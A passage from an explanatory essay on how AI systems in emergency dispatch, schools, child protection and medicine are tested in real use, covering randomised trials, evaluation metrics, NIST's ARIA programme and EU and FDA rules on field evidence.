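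Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, then ran a randomised trial on live calls. When the software suspected a cardiac arrest, they randomised whether the dispatcher saw a warning. The software performed as well as before, recognising 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers. But the warnings made little difference. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the confirmed cardiac arrests when they saw a warning and 90.5% when they did not, a gap that could be due to chance. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest either way.

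False alarms may be part of the reason. About 82% of the warnings concerned calls without a confirmed cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had good reason to doubt them. If they had acted on every warning, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. That might be worthwhile, because a missed cardiac arrest is usually fatal, but it depends on who else is waiting for an ambulance.

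The trial's design also left little room for improvement. Blomberg and colleagues had planned for a difference of ten percentage points, but they could compare only calls that had triggered a warning, and dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of those cardiac arrests unaided. Even if dispatchers had heeded every warning, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points. With 654 calls, the results are compatible with anything from slightly worse recognition to a gain of about seven points, which would have been most of the possible benefit. The trial therefore failed to show a benefit but did not rule one out.

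The trial randomised calls rather than dispatchers, so every dispatcher received warnings on some calls but not others, and may have come to treat the absence of a warning as reassurance. That would have worsened recognition in the comparison group and made the software look more effective than it was. *Optimising telecommunicator recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (2024) found no other randomised trial on the subject.

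### Good practice and bad exams

The clearest randomised evidence of harm comes from a school. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on similar problems, and then they took an exam without books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned some classes to practise with only their textbook and notes. Other classes also had either a plain chatbot built on GPT-4 or a version given the solutions and instructed to offer hints instead of answers.

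| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Unaided exam score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores. A school that tracked only practice scores would have judged both versions successful. The pupils would not have corrected that judgment, because those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less.

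GPT-4 answered the practice problems correctly only 51% of the time, so the plain chatbot is a doubtful example of a working system. But its mistakes do not seem to be the main cause of the harm. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?", and Bastani and colleagues concluded that they were using the chatbot as a crutch. A current model would make far fewer mistakes on school maths, but pupils could copy from it just as easily.

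The researchers caught the harm early, since their experiment covered about 15% of one term's maths curriculum. One of them, Alp Sungu, told PsyPost that he had not expected the harm (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). The final version of the paper has a more careful title, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

Newer evidence is more encouraging. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had American undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on an unaided test right afterwards, and by a smaller margin a week later. They had spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and looking for information. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them.

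The results probably differ more because of how students used AI than because the models improved. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines many studies, found no reliable difference in learning between versions of ChatGPT, although the versions it compared are now old.

AI can also harm pupils when only their teacher uses it. *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, reports a trial in which teachers at a chain of Turkish schools were randomly assigned to receive an AI assistant or not. Those who received it used it mainly to prepare lessons and exercises. Their pupils found the courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important, and the pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, a small effect. Average marks did not change, but pupils of the weaker teachers did worse.

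The trial involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils over ten weeks, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Sungu suspects that weaker teachers used the AI's material unchanged while better ones revised it, but nobody observed the lessons or analysed the material. Teachers in the comparison group were free to use other AI tools, so the trial may understate AI's effect on teaching.

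### A feared tool in child protection

American child protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect a year and cannot investigate them all. Some use a score to help decide which families to visit. Critics fear that such scores repeat the bias in old records, and some states have held off adopting them. One county's score predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. Like the health score that predicted cost, it used a measurable stand-in for what the agency cared about, in this case whether the child was in danger.

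In a trial with a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, randomly chose which reported families' scores the county's social workers could see. In the group with scores, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same. Social workers also investigated low-risk Black children less often, bringing the rate close to that for other low-risk children. Gaps in harm between racial and income groups roughly halved, but those estimates were inconclusive, and only 4% of the children were Black.

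Social workers consulted the score in at least 73% of decisions but did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. They used information that the score lacked and visited more of the children who later turned out to be at risk of harm. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone.

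Hospital admissions are a much better measure than agreement with the score, but a family under investigation might be more reluctant to take an injured child to hospital. The same teams also handled families with and without scores, so they may have applied what they learned from one group to the other, which would hide part of the tool's benefit.

A second trial had similar results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which child welfare supervisors were given a risk score. The children at highest risk received more services and foster placements, later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial gaps did not widen. Reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care no longer lived with the families that people had reported.

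These results show why predictions of harm also need testing. If the county had rejected the tool because of a plausible prediction about bias, more children would probably have been injured. The results do not show that every risk score used on families is safe.

### Harms that a trial can hide

A trial measures the difference between two groups, so it can mislead when a system used on one group affects the other. Suppose a hospital connects 500 of 1,000 patients to the hypothetical infection alarm, and the same nurses look after all of them. Without the alarm, 20 patients in each group would deteriorate. With it, nurses reach the monitored patients sooner and the others later, so 15 deteriorate in the first group and 25 in the second. The trial shows 40% fewer deteriorations among monitored patients, but the hospital's total is still 40, the same as without the alarm.

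Chicago would have made the opposite error if it had randomly hidden half of its gunshot alerts. The remaining alerts would have delayed every other caller in a district, so comparing calls within the district would have shown no delay. Researchers can avoid both errors by randomising whole wards or districts, or by switching the system on and off for everyone in randomly chosen weeks.

A trial that randomly gave AI scribes to some doctors could measure how much more they billed. But if insurers responded by cutting payments equally for both groups, comparing the groups would not reveal the cut, even in a trial with hundreds of hospitals.

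Slow loss of skill is easier to study, though few trials do so. The AI Consult trial enrolled patients for only 12 weeks, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on such a tool could erode clinicians' skills. A longer trial alone would not reveal this, because clinicians who had lost skill would still have the tool's help. In the colonoscopy trials, lost skill may even have made the software look better than it is.

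Bastani and colleagues found the harm at the Turkish school because they took the chatbot away before the exam. Penda could run a similar test by comparing clinicians who have used AI Consult for a year with others who have never had it, while both groups work without it for a week. Some patients would lose the tool's protection that week, so testing the clinicians on invented cases first would be safer.

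## What evaluators measure and what the rules require

The researchers at the Turkish school tested the people who used the system. Most evaluators test only the software, and the law does not yet require them to do much more.

### 791 measures of ethical AI

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected the measures that computer scientists have proposed for checking whether AI respects principles such as fairness and privacy. They screened 1,618 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2023, and took 791 measures from 257 of them. For each measure, they recorded which part of the system it applies to, what property it measures, what hazard it could reveal and what harm might follow. For example, a measure of a bank's lending software might compare approval rates between two groups. The hazard is that one group gets fewer approvals, and the harm is that people go without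 loans. The idea of linking measures to hazards and harms comes from the safety theory behind STPA.

| Part of the system | Share of measures that examine it |
|---|---|
| Model | 57% |
| Output | 43% |
| Users' interaction with the output | 25% |
| Data | 16% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some measures cover several parts. Very few cover a whole system, and most of those record its energy use or emissions.

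The measures of how users interact with a system come closest to capturing the harms seen in hospitals and courts. Some record how often people accept the system's suggestions, or how far it shifts the point at which they decide to act, and these could reveal whether it has displaced their own judgment. But 137 of the 791 measures rely on people's reports of their own experience, which they can misjudge, as the Turkish pupils did.

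Rismani and colleagues found no case of anyone tracing a measurement of a single component to a harm that users experienced. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Only a few papers, all on energy use, explained how to use a measure for long-term monitoring. The measures of wider social harm left out economic effects, so a developer relying on them could not have detected a contest over medical billing.

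The search shows that a developer who looks in the computing literature for a ready-made measure of harm in use will mostly find ways to test a model. It covered mainly computing journals and conferences and would have missed most field trials by doctors and economists, so it does not show that nobody measures such harm.

### Medical devices without outcome trials

Makers of AI medical devices have published little evidence on patient outcomes either. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Twelve had posted results, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

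A search like this can miss trials that a company registered abroad or under another product name, but even if there were ten times as many outcome evaluations, they would cover about 2% of the devices. A better objection is that many devices don't need such a trial. Software that makes a scan quicker without changing the image is unlikely to affect deaths, and a hospital would learn more from a study of staff time.

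The FDA wrote in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) that developers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It said that users' behaviour and the way a device fits into existing work can change how a system performs.

### Specifying the context before choosing measures

In March 2026, Holmes and colleagues proposed that organisations describe the deployment context before they choose any measures. They call this *context specification* and intend it to prevent three errors. Evaluators may wrongly attribute effects to the model, or they may rely on a convenient measure that drifts away from what people care about. Managers may decide whether to deploy a system using numbers that have no stable relationship to its effects on people.

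The process goes roughly like this:

1. List the people who will choose, use, oversee or feel the effects of the system, and collect documents about the work it will change.
2. Ask those people what matters to them. A language model can summarise the documents, but informal workarounds and time pressure usually come to light only in conversation.
3. Turn their concerns into clearly defined things to measure.
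4. Describe how the system could bring about each effect, and pick signs that would reveal it.
5. Record all this in a short "Context Brief", along with what remains unknown and which questions only observation in use can answer.

For the hypothetical infection alarm, part of the brief might look like this:

| Question | What to measure | Possible sign | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager asks whether the alarm finds infections | Detection | Share of infected patients for whom it sounds | Old patient records |
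| A nurse asks whether it will take her away from other patients | Diverted care | How long other patients wait after calling for help | The ward |
| A doctor asks whether nurses will stop looking for themselves | Over-reliance | Infections that nurses spot when the alarm stays silent | The ward, over several months |

The alarm's original specification covered only detection. The brief would tell the hospital that it cannot answer the other two questions from old records.

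The proposal was untested when Holmes and colleagues published it. Their rail operator example is hypothetical, and they call for trials in real organisations with limited time and staff. They also warn that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date, and that many organisations lack people who can run such an exercise. In an earlier workshop, general practices in England had time for only three of the eleven challenge cards, and context specification requires more than that.

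The result also depends heavily on whom the organisation invites. If a hospital preparing to buy an AI scribe consults only its own staff, nobody may mention the cost to insurers and employers.

### ARIA's three kinds of test

Reva Schwartz, who co-wrote the proposal, had earlier helped design an evaluation programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), combines scripted tests of a model, *red teaming* (people trying to make the system misbehave) and tests with ordinary users. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues.

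Each application was a chatbot for one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals or planning a trip. These tasks stood in for more serious ones. Keeping quiet about a plot twist, for example, represented protecting private information. Annotators then assessed 508 conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk, and published three examples:

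| Application | Scripted tests | Red teaming | Ordinary users | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The rows can't be compared with one another because the applications had different tasks. Within a row, the measured risk depended heavily on the kind of test, and in these examples scripted tests did not reliably predict the risk with ordinary users. The television guide looked nearly twice as risky with ordinary users as in the scripted tests, while the meal planner looked less than half as risky. The meal planner's script had only eight prompts, including a request for burgers as raw as possible, so it may have been harder than what most people ask.

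The scores are preliminary, and NIST is still working out how to express their uncertainty. In one set of 741 judgments about whether an application had broken its rules during a conversation, human annotators could not decide in 111.

NIST's "field testing" is also less realistic than a trial in a workplace. Its evaluation plan describes "pseudo-real world conditions", and testers were told to imagine they wanted to plan a meal or a trip. Like the Oxford experiment with invented patients, such a test could reveal that people leave out important details, but not that a tool takes nurses away from their patients or rewards a hospital for extra diagnoses. NIST has said it may extend ARIA to effects on the workforce if it has the resources.

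### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and AI inside products that other laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Article 27 will require some organisations to assess the likely impact on fundamental rights before they deploy Annex III systems.

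That duty does not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's main rules on Annex III systems until 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and those on AI inside regulated products until 2 August 2028 (ComplexDiscovery). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the burden on companies to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

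The assessment will at least make organisations think about the people a system affects. But it is about rights, and many of the harms in hospitals and police forces do not obviously violate rights. A hospital could complete a careful assessment without asking how long nurses take to answer an alarm.

*Article 60* of the Act also allows, but does not require, companies to test Annex III high-risk systems in real conditions according to a written plan. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to AI in regulated products. For some of these products, such as vehicles, each member state decides whether to allow testing, and *Article 60a* gives its purpose as checking that the system meets the Act's requirements. Engineers would call this verification, even though it happens on a real road. The postponement does not cover the articles on testing, so companies should already be able to use Article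 60.

The US FDA has so far asked questions about measuring AI devices in use but has not set new requirements. Its latest discussion paper, from August 2026, concerns devices built on generative AI. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a two-part approach the agency is considering. Developers would first test a device on benchmarks, then confirm the results clinically through past patients' data, a silent trial, clinicians' reviews or a prospective study, depending on the risk.

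*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two parts to verification and validation. The comparison is fair if clinicians use the device during the confirmation, but if developers only run it on old records, the confirmation is more verification with better data.

The FDA stresses in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency has made AI guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027. In December 2026, the patient-safety organisation ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in use. None of this applies to gunshot detectors or billing software, which are not medical devices.

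### Whether a required assessment has ever foreseen such a harm

It is unclear whether anyone carrying out a legally required assessment has ever foreseen a harm from an AI system that met its specification. Duong in England, Elish at Duke and Google's researchers in Thailand all spotted problems early, but none of them was carrying out a mandatory assessment.

That is weak evidence of how well mandatory assessments work. Nobody has had to comply with the European duty yet, so it has no record. And when a city drops a system because of an assessment, researchers have no harm to study. Still, there is some reason to doubt that mandatory assessments work well. Holmes and colleagues cite experience with AI impact assessments suggesting that organisations can lack the expertise to do them well, and an official who has already chosen a system has little reason to look hard for problems.

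After December 2027, researchers in Europe could test how well assessments predict harm. They could take a random sample of assessments and list the harms that each one named. Two years later, other researchers who had not seen the lists could visit the organisations and record the harms that had occurred. The researchers would need to count the predicted harms that never happened as well as those that did.

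### Should regulators require field evidence?

Supporters of a legal requirement can argue that the alternatives have worked poorly. Scores on medical exams did not predict how people would fare with a chatbot, which is why Bean and colleagues called for tests with human users before release. Companies also have little reason to pay for field evidence voluntarily, since a company that runs a trial may get a bad result while a competitor sells a similar product by citing a benchmark. The people who are harmed may have no say in the purchase, like the callers in Chicago who waited longer for the police. A legal requirement would hold competitors to the same rule and could protect people who have no say.

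The main argument against requiring evidence before use is that people go without a useful tool while the evidence is gathered. If a law had for two years barred other counties from using the child-protection score that Grimon and Mills tested, some children there would probably have been injured as a result. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to beneficial tools and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers, so it has an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is legitimate.

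An invented example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a tool would save 100 lives a year across a country's hospitals if it works well, and cause 100 deaths a year if it does harm. A one-year trial would show which it does. Without a trial, nobody would notice the harm for five years. The table gives the expected number of lives lost under each policy, compared with knowing from the start whether the tool saves lives.

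| Chance that the tool is harmful | Launch everywhere now | Keep it out of use until a small trial ends | Give it to a random half of hospitals for the trial year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 95 | 50 |
| 10% | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 50 |
| 40% | 200 | 60 | 50 |

If harmful tools are rare, a requirement to wait causes more deaths than it prevents. Waiting is better than launching immediately only when the chance of harm is above about 17%. Giving the tool to half the hospitals is the best of the three policies when that chance is between 10% and 50%, because half the country gets any benefit while everyone learns whether the tool helps.

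Nobody knows the real chance. Incident databases don't count systems that cause no trouble, and Lunde found outcome evaluations for only three devices. The randomised trials in clinics and child protection mostly found no sign of net harm, which suggests the chance may be fairly low for well-run projects. But organisations that agree to a trial probably have better tools and more careful staff than most. The example also assumes that a one-year trial would reveal any harm, but it might miss a slow loss of skill or a change in what insurers pay.

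Cost is a serious objection to large field trials but not to short observational studies. Few small companies could afford a trial large enough to detect modest effects on deaths in primary care, but Elish's fieldwork at Duke took only about 35 hours. A regulator could require a few days of observation for most tools and reserve large trials for those that could kill people or would be hard to withdraw.

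Developers could also object that the evidence goes out of date. Agweyu and colleagues tested a tool built on GPT-4o in 2025, and by the time they reported the results, much better models were available. Repeating a large trial for every update would be impractical. Still, a better model would not fix some of the problems that field studies find, such as a slow internet connection at a Thai clinic or a shortage of officers in a Chicago police district.

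The FDA has raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. This would reduce the delay, but it would be safe only if the monitoring were good. Arnold & Porter's summary mentions repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples, and watching for a decline in performance. These all focus on the device, but a model's accuracy can rise while more patients die, as in the radiotherapy example, so regulators would also need to track what happens to patients and how staff spend their time.

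Monitoring also achieves little unless somebody can act on the results. In Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), ECRI's Marcus Schabacker urges hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. A hospital could write both into the purchase contract without waiting for a regulator.
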